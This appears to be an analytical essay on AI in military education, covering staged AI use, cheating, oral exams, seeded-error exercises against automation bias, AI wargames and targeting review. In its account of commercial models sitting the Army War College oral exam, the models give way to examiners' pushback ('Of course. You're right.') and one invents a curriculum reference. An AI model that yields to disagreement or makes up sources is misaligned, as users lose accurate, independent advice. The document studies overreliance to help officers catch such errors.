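In 2026 the Air Force Academy's new dean, Brigadier General James Valpiani, presented a plan to introduce AI in stages, according to Colorado Politics' *Air Force Academy cadets will need to learn to think for themselves*. Cadets would start with almost no AI, and supervised or oral tests would show what they can do themselves. Later, they would use AI as a tutor, critic, simulator and collaborator. At the highest level, they could use it in their final-year projects.

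Valpiani's reason is partly that some cadets never used AI in high school and others used it too much. He told the academy's board that overuse or misuse had left gaps in cadets' preparation. Unaided tests at the start would show teachers which cadets need help before chatbot use hides the problem.

The four roles demand different amounts of work from the cadet. A tutor could ask questions about a battle until the cadet can explain it. A critic requires the cadet to write a draft first. As a simulator, AI might play an enemy commander who reacts to the cadet's moves. A collaborator does part of the work itself, so it is sensible to leave that role until last, because cadets who reach it too early could end up like the Turkish students who asked for the answers.

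A shortage of teachers could weaken the unaided stage that the rest of the plan depends on, because oral and supervised tests take more staff time than essays that cadets write in their rooms. A survey showed that the dean's organisation had lost more than 100 positions, including support staff and contractors, and employees reported chronic overwork. The Air Force has agreed to restore 26 civilian faculty posts.

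### Does the right order differ for a cadet and a colonel?

Lacey is right to distinguish colonels from schoolchildren. A colonel who has planned dozens of operations can tell when a draft plan omits fuel. The main danger for colonels is losing that skill, which regular practice without AI should help to prevent. Cadets don't yet have that experience and may never acquire it if they rely on AI. For them, the evidence favours working unaided first and using a tutor that doesn't give them the answers.

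But rank is a poor guide to what an officer already knows. War colleges teach strategy and national policy to officers who have spent 20 years mostly on tactics and operations, so a colonel may be an expert on moving a brigade but a beginner on economic sanctions. On sanctions, the colonel is much like Shen and Tamkin's engineers, who were competent professionals learning something new. A war college could let students use AI from the start to plan a brigade's move, but ask them to write their own analysis of sanctions before they see a model's.

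Majors at staff college may lose the most by using AI from the start. They know tactics, but many are learning to plan for a large headquarters for the first time, and language models make it very easy to avoid learning that skill. They could write one or two complete plans alone and then compare them with a model's, which would take only a small part of the year.

Lacey's argument will also weaken with time, because it relies on today's war-college students having built their careers without AI. Today's new cadets will reach war college in the 2040s, and by then a college will no longer be able to assume that its students have ever planned anything without AI.

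### Unauthorised use

None of these sequences will work if students secretly use AI in the unaided part. Devine, an Army instructor, and Graham, a recent graduate of an Army course, write that such cheating is becoming pervasive. They describe essays and theses whose arguments look flawless at first but contain bizarre reasoning and incorrect citations. Several students have admitted that a chatbot wrote some or all of their work. Some said they had spent more time fooling AI detectors than writing their own thoughts.

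Devine and Graham acknowledge that they have little hard evidence, because AI cheating is difficult to prove. They quote Lacey's estimate that well over half of his students used AI despite attempted restrictions, but this covers only one teacher's classes. Some of the use may also not have broken a clear rule, since policies differ between institutions and shift between bans and conditional permission.

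Devine and Graham think officers use AI because their workloads are heavy and it offers a quick, private way to get the work done. They cite a 2015 study by Leonard Wong and Stephen Gerras, who argued that the Army makes so many demands on officers that they become used to certifying things that are not true. If that is right, another signed promise not to use AI will achieve little. Devine and Graham suggest assigning less reading and having students write in college software that records how an essay develops. A student could still retype a chatbot's text into it, but could not upload a finished paper.

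Devine and Graham would assume that students will use AI on anything they do outside a supervised room, and would design two kinds of assessment around this. In "AI-proof" work, students might analyse a situation as it unfolds and brief it live to a small group. In "AI-infused" work, the college judges how well students use the tool. In one prototype, an AI agent helped students develop courses of action, then gave them feedback on how well they had used it. Devine and Graham want teachers to keep the final say on grades, partly because a badly designed agent could give wrong advice.

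### When AI passes the war college's exam

Oral exams are the most obvious defence against cheating, because a student cannot consult a chatbot while answering a professor. *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* (Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton, 2026) reports that all four commercial models tested passed the college's oral exam.

Students take this exam after their core courses, and it counts for less than 10% of their final grade. Examiners who have not taught the student choose three questions from a list of 12 that students have seen in advance. The student gives a five-minute answer to each one and then takes ten minutes of follow-up questions. The examiners mark how well the student integrates ideas from the courses, thinks strategically and communicates. A student needs at least a B in all three categories to pass.

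In February and March 2026, eight teachers on three panels examined the models by voice, asking two or three questions from the official list and follow-up questions of their own. The models received no syllabus or readings. The table shows the models' grades, averaged across panels and categories on a scale where 4.33 is an A+.

| Model | Average | Lowest and highest grade | Number of grades |
|---|---|---|---|
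| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.98 (A) | B+ to A+ | 16 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 3.38 (B+) | B− to A− | 15 |
| Grok 4.2 | 3.38 (B+) | B to A− | 13 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 3.28 (B+) | B to A− | 13 |

The claim that every model passed rests on combined grades. ChatGPT received at least one B− in a single category, and a student whose final grade in a category was a B− would have failed.

The comparison with students is also rough. The examiners knew they were marking AI, and no students went through the same sessions, some of which lasted only 15 minutes. One examiner gave grades averaging in the A range but predicted below-average to failing ones in a survey afterwards. Claude's lead was statistically significant, but the test treated the 57 grades as independent, although they came from only eight people. Claude also named one of its examiners, Nagl, among the key thinkers behind American counterinsurgency strategy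 in Iraq, which may have helped its marks.

The follow-up questions exposed more than the prepared answers. ChatGPT described an outdated procurement process as current and invented a reference to the college's curriculum. Gemini confused the Army's operating concept with the one all the services share. The examiners noticed because they knew the subject, which supports Woessner's point about knowledge coming first. The models also tended to give way when examiners disagreed. When an examiner challenged Claude over a planning error, it replied, "Of course. You're right." An officer who gets a model to agree has therefore learned little about who was right.

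Boyce and colleagues conclude that the exam tests whether students grasp strategic ideas, but not whether they can make independent decisions with serious consequences. It is still useful against cheating because students have to answer in person. But they know the 12 questions and could memorise a model's answer to each, so the opening five minutes are weak evidence of their own thinking. Examiners could give the follow-up more weight and use it to raise one sound objection and one unsound one. A good student should change position only in response to the sound one.

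### Replacing the long thesis

Hegseth has made live assessment official policy for the war colleges. RedState reported that he replaced the 80-page thesis with AI-assisted wargames and stressful decision exercises, with immediate effect. He also announced adversarial oral boards, at which students will no longer be able to "hide behind academic ghost writers or generative SI".

His argument about authorship is strong. A chatbot can now write much of a thesis, so a college that marks only the finished text cannot be sure whose work it is marking. Questioning the student would reveal a good deal, but the oral boards could do that for a thesis too. Devine and Graham still value essays because composing an argument makes people think. A student who works on one question for months has to deal with sources that contradict each other, which a game lasting a few hours can hardly reproduce. A college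 could have kept a shorter thesis and made its author defend it.

Of the new assessments, the oral board would test what an officer knows without AI, while the AI-assisted wargame would test the officer and the tool together. A high score in the wargame could come from good judgement or from following a good model. To tell which, examiners would need to see what the officer decided before receiving the model's advice.

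### Should wargames decide promotions?

Robert Rubel, the former wargaming director who objects to using games to select officers, bases his case on the Naval War College's history. Before the Second World War, students helped explore how a war with Japan might go, in a series of games that lasted two decades. Rubel credits the college with working out the logic of aircraft-carrier operations before the Navy had commissioned its first carrier. The games also showed that the fleet would have to advance across the Pacific in stages to stay supplied. After the war, the college separated research from teaching, and students played games mainly to reinforce what they had heard in class.

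Players can make discoveries like these only if they are free to try ideas that fail. When a promotion depends on the result, accepting an AI tool's recommendation may be the safe choice, because an officer who rejects it and loses will have more to explain.

The Pentagon is already making such tests part of the promotion process. Military Times' *Pentagon adds new ‘warfighter’ evaluation for officers seeking first star* (2026) describes the Joint Warfighter Evaluation, which colonels and Navy captains will take before boards consider them for one-star rank. The first round is due between February and June 2027. Fox News reviewed internal plans, which the Pentagon had not confirmed, to test up to about 2,800 officers in the five services. Some will play against an AI-powered opponent. Navy captains will travel to the Naval War College for a three-hour written test and a wargame of two to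 three hours. The U.S. Naval War College's *Navy Introduces Joint Warfighter Evaluation Pilot for Future Flag Officers* confirms that the games will be used, alongside existing records, to judge captains' fitness for promotion.

There is a reasonable case for the new evaluation, because commanders have to decide under pressure and performance reports may not show how well they do it. Stuart Scheller, the Pentagon adviser in charge, said the current system contains people who are "very good at navigating their careers". He also said performance reports will remain the "bedrock" of promotion, and that the department has not decided how much the new evaluation will count.

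One short game is still a noisy measure. Suppose the better of two officers wins 60% of their games against each other. A single game would rank them wrongly 40% of the time, and even a best-of-five series would do so about 32% of the time. Evaluators can reduce this problem by marking the decisions as well as the result, provided they agree on what a good decision is.

The remote versions raise the problem of cheating again. The Army plans to give about 900 colonels a remote written assessment, and Devine and Graham would expect unsupervised candidates to use AI on it. Unless the Army supervises the colonels or openly permits AI, one who follows the rules could lose a promotion to brigadier general to one who breaks them.

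## How can exercises teach officers to challenge a recommendation?

In an exercise, unlike in a war, the instructor can know in advance when the AI is wrong. Instructors can put deliberate mistakes, called seeded errors, in the AI's advice and see which students catch them. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants and concluded that the most promising way to reduce automation bias is getting people to check the advice themselves. Few of the participants were soldiers, so military colleges have to apply the results with some care.

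### An exercise from start to finish

Suppose 16 majors work through a series of short cases. Each case consists of a page of reports and a question with a definite answer, such as whether a battalion can use a certain bridge tonight. For each case, every student works alone through five steps:

1. Read the reports, write down an answer and estimate the chance that it is right, from 50% to 100%.
2. Read the AI's recommendation.
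3. Check its most important claim against a source the AI did not use, for example by phoning an instructor who plays the engineer.
4. Decide.
5. Write one sentence giving the evidence for the decision.

After the last case, the class reviews the results. If each case takes five minutes, students can do 24 in two hours and spend a third hour on the review. Yes-or-no questions are much simpler than a campaign plan, but they let the instructor count mistakes.

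### Answering before seeing the advice

Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested whether a pause before the advice helps people notice errors. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI picked correctly 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. Researchers call such methods cognitive forcing functions. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, trace them to aviation and medicine, where checklists serve a similar purpose.

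| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing functions modestly reduced reliance on wrong advice, by 16 percentage points or 0.36 standard deviations. On the questions the AI got wrong, people still did much better without AI. Since the overall scores were almost equal, people who had to pause must also have done slightly worse when the AI was right (roughly 67% against 72%). *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) also notes that forcing functions reduce reliance on correct advice.

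None of the three devices did significantly better than the others. A 30-second wait adds only 12 minutes over 24 cases, but a written answer also gives the instructor something to score.

People who write down an answer before seeing the AI's may still abandon it. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had 150 people judge defendants in three criminal cases. In the third case, the AI's assessment contradicted the testimony. Of the people who judged before seeing the assessment, 66% were right, compared with 37% of those who judged afterwards. But once the first group had seen it, only 43% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% in the other group when they responded to the same assessment.

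Of the 74 people who made a judgment before seeing the AI's, only ten adopted its wrong verdict outright. Another 32 ended up choosing a "medium" probability of guilt, so the bad advice seems to have led more people to hedge than to accept the verdict. Military students might hedge too, by approving a doubtful plan "with caution". The instructor should make them either approve or reject the plan, and ask anyone who changes an answer which new fact justified the change.

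The technique does not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias in psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence, particularly among people who do not much enjoy hard thinking. Romeo and Conti also describe a study in which doctors who judged first sometimes stuck to their own mistakes, or relaxed too much when the AI agreed with them.

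Buçinca, Agudo and their colleagues also tested people while the forcing functions were in place. A college wants officers to keep the habit when nobody makes them pause. It should therefore repeat the test a few months later, without the first step, to see whether students still catch the errors.

### How many errors to plant

In the meal experiment, 25% of the AI's answers were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 24% of the AI's suggestions were wrong. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. Experience helped, but not enough for an instructor to exempt senior officers from the exercise.

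An exercise with many wrong recommendations quickly gives a useful measure of how well students catch errors, but it also teaches them that the tool is worse than it is. With a realistic error rate of 5%, 24 cases would contain about one error, and instructors would learn little about a student from whether they caught it. A college could therefore start with a drill in which six or more of the 24 recommendations are wrong, and tell students that the rate is artificially high. Later it could hide two or three errors in an exercise that lasts several days, which is closer to how officers would encounter errors on the job.

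The errors should also be of different kinds. Romeo and Conti cite research by Matzen and colleagues, who found that people had more trouble noticing when the AI had missed a target than when it had marked something by mistake. Ghosh and colleagues list four ways to spoil a plan: leave out an essential step, add a pointless one, make one wrong, or put the steps in a bad order. For example, a military plan might leave out a refuelling stop, or have the artillery cross a bridge before anyone has secured it.

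Students must be able to find each planted error by checking the reports or making a phone call. Otherwise, the instructor rewards suspicion and luck. The instructor should identify every planted error at the review so that nobody leaves with a false figure in their notes.

### Whether to warn students

A general course on AI may not be enough to keep people from following wrong recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors given recommendations with errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower than those given error-free ones (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

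No group worked without AI, so part of that gap may come from losing good advice in three cases rather than from following bad advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so the training may have helped somewhat, but it clearly did not fully protect the doctors from bad advice.

A more specific warning can make people check an AI system's recommendations more thoroughly. In an experiment by Kupfer and colleagues, included in Romeo and Conti's review, 93 people chose job candidates with help from an AI dashboard. Those who knew that the system could make errors checked its recommendations more thoroughly, and people who checked more thoroughly tended to make better decisions. Stressing personal responsibility had no significant effect on checking. Reminding officers that they are accountable may be right for other reasons, but it is a weak way to teach them to check recommendations.

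Too strong a warning could make students ignore good advice. Dobos and colleagues suspected this had happened with some Australian cadets. A sensible compromise is to tell students that some recommendations are wrong, without saying how many or which.

### Varying the AI's reliability and switching it off

Consistently accurate aids lead to more automation-bias errors, so the AI's reliability should vary during the exercise in a pattern that students can discover, rather than at random. For example, the tool might be right nearly every time about roads but much less often about river crossings, because its maps of them are old.

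The order in which officers see a tool's strengths and weaknesses matters too. Nourani and colleagues, also covered by Romeo and Conti, found that people who saw an AI's strengths first relied on it more and made more errors, while people who saw its weaknesses first made fewer errors but underestimated what it could do. Half of the class could start with the roads and the other half with the rivers, then compare at the review how much they trusted the same tool.

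Students should do some cases without AI so that the instructor can tell whether they missed an error because the case was hard or because the AI misled them. The simplest arrangement is for half the class to do the first six cases unaided and the other half the last six. In the longer exercise, the instructor could cut the connection to the AI without notice halfway through a plan, to see whether the staff understand the plan well enough to continue.

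### Why an explanation is a poor substitute for a check

It is tempting to replace the third step with an explanation from the AI, which takes seconds to produce. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often increased misplaced trust:

- Heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced the AI, improved radiologists' accuracy only when the AI was right. When it was wrong, they tended to encourage over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the highlighted areas.
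- In a study of 220 psychiatrists, very simple explanations were the most misleading when the AI was wrong.
- In a study of 1,403 people making hiring decisions, complex explanations took so much mental effort that people had trouble using them.

*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that doctors benefited much less from a model when its answers were biased, and that adding the model's chain of thought did not restore the benefit.

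Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes with AI help. According to *AI Watchdog*, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them took less effort than solving the problem. A planning tool that links its claim about a bridge to the relevant page of an engineer's survey therefore helps a student more than one that writes three paragraphs on why the northern route is best.

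Students also need time to check the AI's recommendation. In an experiment by Cao and colleagues, people who had less time after seeing the AI's suggestion stayed closer to it. An instructor who is running late should drop a few cases and keep the full time for step three.

A second opinion from other models is quicker than a phone call. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors trained in AI worked through six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial did not test the light and the accuracy figure separately, so it cannot show how much each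 one helped. Different models can also make the same mistake, so students should check some recommendations with green lights as well as those with red ones.

### Who argues against the AI

In a staff exercise, the instructor can appoint someone to challenge the recommendation before the group decides. There is little direct evidence on whether a student, an instructor or another model does this best, but there is some on what the challenger should ask.

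Ghosh and colleagues had 214 people review AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks. The researchers had put an error in three of the plans. One group identified the assumptions behind each step before giving feedback. Another considered what would happen if a step changed. A third did both, and a fourth did neither.

People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed plans, and people who asked "what if" accepted the most. The difference between those two groups was small but significant, while neither group differed significantly from people who had no prompts. Doing both exercises worked no better than looking for assumptions alone. Participants still rated "what if" as more helpful, so a college should not choose its method by asking students which they liked.

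A student assigned to challenge a recommendation could look for one assumption that would change the decision if it were false, such as that the enemy has no artillery within range of a bridge. Students should take turns in this role, because if one person always does it, the others may stop looking for errors. Challengers must also be free to report that they found nothing wrong. If a student tells an AI model to object to a plan, it will nearly always do so, even when the plan has no flaw, so its objections need checking too.

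### Giving reasons and reviewing them

Asking students to give a one-sentence reason for changing an answer helps the instructor distinguish those who rechecked the evidence from those who deferred to the AI. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists recorded why they changed their assessments of mammograms after seeing AI output. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to something they had overlooked, and sometimes they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI. For a major, "I missed the date on the second report" is a good reason to change an answer, but "the AI was sure" is not.

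Students may need to see these reasons again at the review, because their own impression of the AI's influence is unreliable. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, had 185 medical students rank possible diagnoses before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and got worse for 26. Both groups reported more influence from the AI than the remaining students did, so feeling influenced did not show whether the AI had helped. Hayden and colleagues recommend a teacher-led discussion but did not test one.

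Detailed comments on each case look more promising than general feedback about trust. Romeo and Conti cite an experiment in which 160 students managed simulated uncrewed vehicles, and feedback on how well they had calibrated their trust did not help. In *Deliberate practice of diagnostic clinical reasoning reveals low performance*, 121 medical students received detailed comments on 10 or 11 cases, and the scores for their written justifications rose by 40%. The medical students worked without AI and the study had no comparison group, so it offers only indirect support.

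Those students made particularly little use of evidence against a wrong diagnosis. A military instructor could focus the review on which line in the reports should have made the officers doubt the AI.

### Scoring the students

Suppose three students each disagree with the AI in 20 cases, and the AI is right in 12 and wrong in eight. A student decides correctly by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice.

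| Student | Followed right advice (of 12) | Followed wrong advice (of 8) | Correct decisions (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 | 6 | 13 |
| B | 5 | 1 | 12 |
| C | 9 | 2 | 15 |

A and B have almost the same total, and a student who followed the AI every time would also get 12, but A and B need opposite training. A accepted three quarters of the wrong advice and needs practice at finding errors. B caught nearly all the errors but rejected seven good recommendations, and needs practice at recognising when the AI has better evidence. A lecture on the dangers of automation bias might help A but make B worse. C was better than either at telling good advice from bad.

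C is the best choice only if following wrong advice is less than four times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If it is exactly four times as harmful, B and C each lose 11 points (4 + 7 and 8 + 3), while A loses 25. If it is more harmful than that, B does best. Before the exercise, the instructor should decide how serious each mistake is and tell the students.

A class's average score can hide the harm done by incorrect AI advice. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, students' accuracy rose by 13.0 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 9.6 when it was wrong. At those rates, AI would raise the class average as long as it was right more than about 42% of the time.

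The same student can accept wrong advice and also hold on to their own wrong answers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, a study of ear infections, scored these faults separately, and medical students did worse than experienced doctors on both.

A student who is right 70% of the time, working with an AI that is right 78% of the time, would need about 50 cases to produce twenty disagreements if their errors were independent. At five minutes per case, that takes more than four hours, so the instructor may have to combine several sessions. Eight wrong recommendations give only a rough estimate of how often a student follows wrong advice. A student who normally follows a quarter of it would follow none of the eight about 10% of the time, and four or more about 11% of the time. These scores are good enough to decide what a student should practise next,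 but too imprecise to decide a promotion.

Instructors need to count two other kinds of mistake separately. The first is when the student and the AI give the same wrong answer, which a count of disagreements misses. The second is when a student understands the situation but still follows the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists who saw misleading AI estimates of cancer risk changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the AI in 19.4% of the cases they had classified correctly. A major could likewise report that a bridge is too weak for tanks and then approve a plan that sends tanks across it.

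### Fort Leavenworth's AI wargame

On 12 November 2025, 32 students at the US Army's staff college, in two groups of 16, used an AI agent to test their plans for a campaign in the Pacific. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) reports that they played nine turns in a day, at about 20 minutes each, compared with about two turns a day in a normal game with dice. Students and teachers had two hours of instruction beforehand, including how to override the AI.

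*AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, a Small Wars Journal article by the instructors and students behind the game, describes an AI agent that worked mainly as an umpire. Students entered their units' moves in a spreadsheet, and the agent returned 800 to 1,200 words on losses, supplies and new intelligence. The students then discussed the result for 60 to 90 seconds and corrected it if necessary.

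The corrections are the best evidence that students challenged the AI. It underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once, so the students raised the enemy's lethality. They also checked its estimates against tables of missile hit rates. The AI, in turn, identified a fuel shortage at a staging base that the students responsible for supplies had missed. A good exercise should include both AI errors for students to correct and student errors that the AI can catch.

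The organisers mostly measured speed, and the size of the gain is uncertain because they write that the two groups completed nine turns "in total". If this is the sum of both groups' turns, each group played four or five, and the gain was a little over twofold instead of nearly fivefold. The organisers also equate the nine turns with 900 ordinary ones, because the agent ran hundreds of random variations within each turn. But the students did not make new decisions in those variations, which all relied on the same assumptions about the enemy.

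The organisers add that the AI groups found 40% more risks and alternative developments than the groups without AI. They do not explain how they counted these, or how many were found by the students rather than the AI. Groups that play more turns would probably find more risks anyway.

Neither account mentions seeded errors, written first judgements or individual scores. The students caught some of the agent's mistakes, but the share they caught is unknown. The short discussions are also a concern, because 1,000 words take about four minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Ninety seconds is enough to settle a doubt that someone already has, but not to search the whole report for new ones.

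Missed errors matter more when the AI is the umpire, because players learn its mistakes as lessons. If the students had not noticed the missile problem, they would have learned to expect lighter losses. ARI, an advocacy group, warns of such "negative learning" and complains that the Pentagon does not systematically analyse what its wargames achieve.

The organisers want AI wargames to become the default in the college's planning exercises, and list overriding AI output among the three core skills every major should learn. To measure that skill, the instructor could change one figure, such as a ship's fuel use, in the agent's report on three of the nine turns. On every turn, each student would write "accept" or "check" before the group talks. Three extra minutes per turn would add 27 minutes to the exercise, slightly more than the length of one turn.

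### West Point's TEELAWS software

West Point is trying out software that scores cadets' decisions. Cadets at the academy developed it with Perceptronics Solutions and called it TEELAWS, short for Training Ethical Employment of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems. *Cadets work with software using Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bartelt, 2026) describes its use in PY201, a philosophy course. The software deals with autonomous weapons rather than AI recommendations, but cadets practise a related judgement about what to leave to a machine. In an ambush, for example, they divide the mission into smaller tasks and assign each one to the weapon, a human team or the commander.

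The software then gives each course of action an "ethical score". A Bayesian model, which updates probabilities as it takes in facts about the situation, estimates how likely the action is to comply with the law of armed conflict. The software also works out which facts affected the score most and uses them to coach the cadet. An instructor, Major Grace Ryan, said the coaching helped classes discuss whether the tasks they had delegated suited the weapon's capabilities.

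This gives TEELAWS a score for each decision and feedback on the reasons behind it, both of which the Leavenworth game lacked. But the score measures agreement with the model's legal assessment. A cadet could learn which choices raise the score without understanding why, and a lawful action can still be unwise. Bartelt reports what the cadets and Ryan thought of the software, but gives no results on whether anyone's decisions improved.

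The score is itself a machine recommendation, and cadets need to be able to question it. An instructor could enter one false fact, such as listing an occupied school as empty, so that an unlawful strike gets a high score. Cadets who have read the reports should object. To test whether the coaching has a lasting effect, the academy could give it to a random half of the PY201 classes. Later, every cadet would work through new scenarios without the software, and military lawyers would mark their decisions.

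## Can a trained officer still reject AI advice in command?

An officer who has learned to catch AI errors can use that skill in a headquarters only with enough time, information and authority, most of which the organisation controls. It decides how many recommendations each person handles, whose signature a strike needs, and what happens to someone who delays a strike that turns out to have been justified. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told a congressional hearing in September that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Military Times, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She doubted that a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a wrong recommendation and step in before it did harm.

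### How many minutes each recommendation gets

Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 with them, according to the reporter Katrina Manson in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026). These figures measure capacity, not how many targets officers reviewed. Actual strikes have been fewer. The American campaign in Iran settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, and Airwars, which tracks civilian casualties, puts Israel's average in the first 23 days of the Gaza war at about 478 a day.

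The table illustrates how much checking time such volumes would allow and does not describe any real headquarters. It assumes that each recommendation goes to one reviewer, who spends eight hours a day only on checking.

| Recommendations per day | 10 reviewers | 20 reviewers | 50 reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 9.6 minutes | 19 minutes | 48 minutes |
| 1,000 | 4.8 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 24 minutes |
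| 5,000 | 1 minute | 1.9 minutes | 4.8 minutes |

If two people have to check each recommendation separately, the times halve. Halving the number of reviewers has the same effect.

Reviewers can spend more time on some recommendations than on others. Ten reviewers with 1,000 recommendations could spend two minutes on each of 900 and half an hour on each of the other 100. A trained officer may be most useful in choosing those 100. The commander then has to accept that some of those 100 will be late.

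Dividing one day's strikes by one day's staff can make the checking of targets look more rushed than it was. On the first day of the war with Iran, American forces were working from a long-standing target list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. Staff had probably checked many of those targets long before. But old checks go out of date, as the map of Minab did.

The pressure may be worse later in a war. In Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, a former senior military official says that after about two weeks, forces have worked through their prepared list of targets and start demanding new ones. An exercise that covers only the opening day would miss this.

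Heavy workloads can also wear down an officer's scepticism. Manson describes an Army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why it had flagged each target. This is one anecdote, and the targets may have been sound, but it suggests that officers who are sceptical when they graduate may not stay that way.

### What happens before the officer sees the advice

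The joint targeting cycle in American doctrine has six phases. Staff set objectives, develop and rank targets, and analyse which weapons would work. The commander then decides and assigns forces, the forces carry out the strike, and the staff assess the result.

The commander's decision is the fourth phase of the joint targeting cycle, but AI may have shaped the choice in the second. Dorsey and Bo (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that people wrongly regard decision-support systems as harmless because the systems only assist a human. These systems reportedly help to identify, select and nominate targets, which can limit or even exclude meaningful human involvement in decisions with legal consequences. A commander who receives five nominations can reject all five, but may not know which other targets the software ranked lower, or why.

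A long process also gives several people a chance to catch an error, but this helps little if the analyst, the weapons planner and the lawyer all read the same AI-written file.

Standing procedures can make it easier or harder to object. If the rules require a source the AI did not use, a lieutenant can stop a strike by pointing out that the source is missing, without accusing anyone of a mistake. If the rules require only a signature, the lieutenant has to justify the delay personally.

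The law leaves much of this to the armed forces. Lyngaas (2026) explains in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* that the law makes commanders responsible for lethal decisions but sets no explicit limits on where they can use AI in the kill chain. A 2023 Pentagon directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force, but it deals with autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

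### Two accounts of Lavender

Dorsey and Bo's case study is Israel's reported use of AI in Gaza, where the most disputed system is Lavender. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had given officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists of suspected militants. According to the summary in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers did not have to check why the software had picked someone or look at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was a man.

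The army rejected this account. It told *The Guardian* that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives it could attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, wrote that senior intelligence officers and legal advisers examined the recommendations afterwards. Mimran said lawyers and commanders sometimes rejected them.

Elliott (2024), a war-crimes researcher, suggests in *Expedient or Reckless?* that both accounts may be largely true. The army described the tools' purpose and the intended process, while the journalists' sources described what people did in the first weeks of the war. Elliott notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure. The army also announced that it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour.

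Elliott estimates that about ten lawyers were on duty at a time and thinks they could not have reviewed targets properly at that rate. By his figures, each lawyer would have had about 17 minutes per target, which is far longer than 20 seconds but still short for judging who else might be in a building. The number of lawyers is his guess, and he accepts that the army had probably validated some targets before the war.

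A former military lawyer named Cox commented below the article that not every target needs a lawyer's review and that reports based on unnamed sources should be treated with extreme caution. Elliott replied that many of the targets in the first week were probably not urgent enough to justify shortcuts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the London defence institute RUSI, points out that outsiders cannot fully verify the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems. Kahn and colleagues doubt that operators had only seconds.

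In either account, the procedure mattered more than what an individual analyst knew about AI. If the journalists' sources are right, even an expert analyst was not told to look further, and checking only that the target was male would have missed every man the software had wrongly identified. If the army is right, the main protection came from the people who reviewed the analyst's work.

### Rank, agreement and blame

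If an AI system recommends the northern crossing and the brigade commander says it looks right, a captain who objects is also disagreeing with the commander. Other officers may have the same doubt and keep quiet because nobody else has raised it. Psychologists call it groupthink when members of a group suppress disagreement to preserve harmony. AI can make groupthink worse by giving all the officers the same summary, so that they seem to have reached the same view independently.

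Britain has tried to deal with groupthink through its institutions. An official inquiry into the Iraq war criticised the flawed intelligence behind the case for invasion, and in 2018 the Ministry of Defence responded with a handbook called *The Good Operation*. The handbook tells staff that everyone can challenge a plan and explains how to make a "reasonable challenge". It also recommends seeking outside opinions and using red teams, groups whose job is to argue against a plan. In 2022 the ministry set up an office for this kind of work.

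Commanders can easily ignore a red team in a distant office, but a team that works alongside the planners every day may come to share their assumptions.

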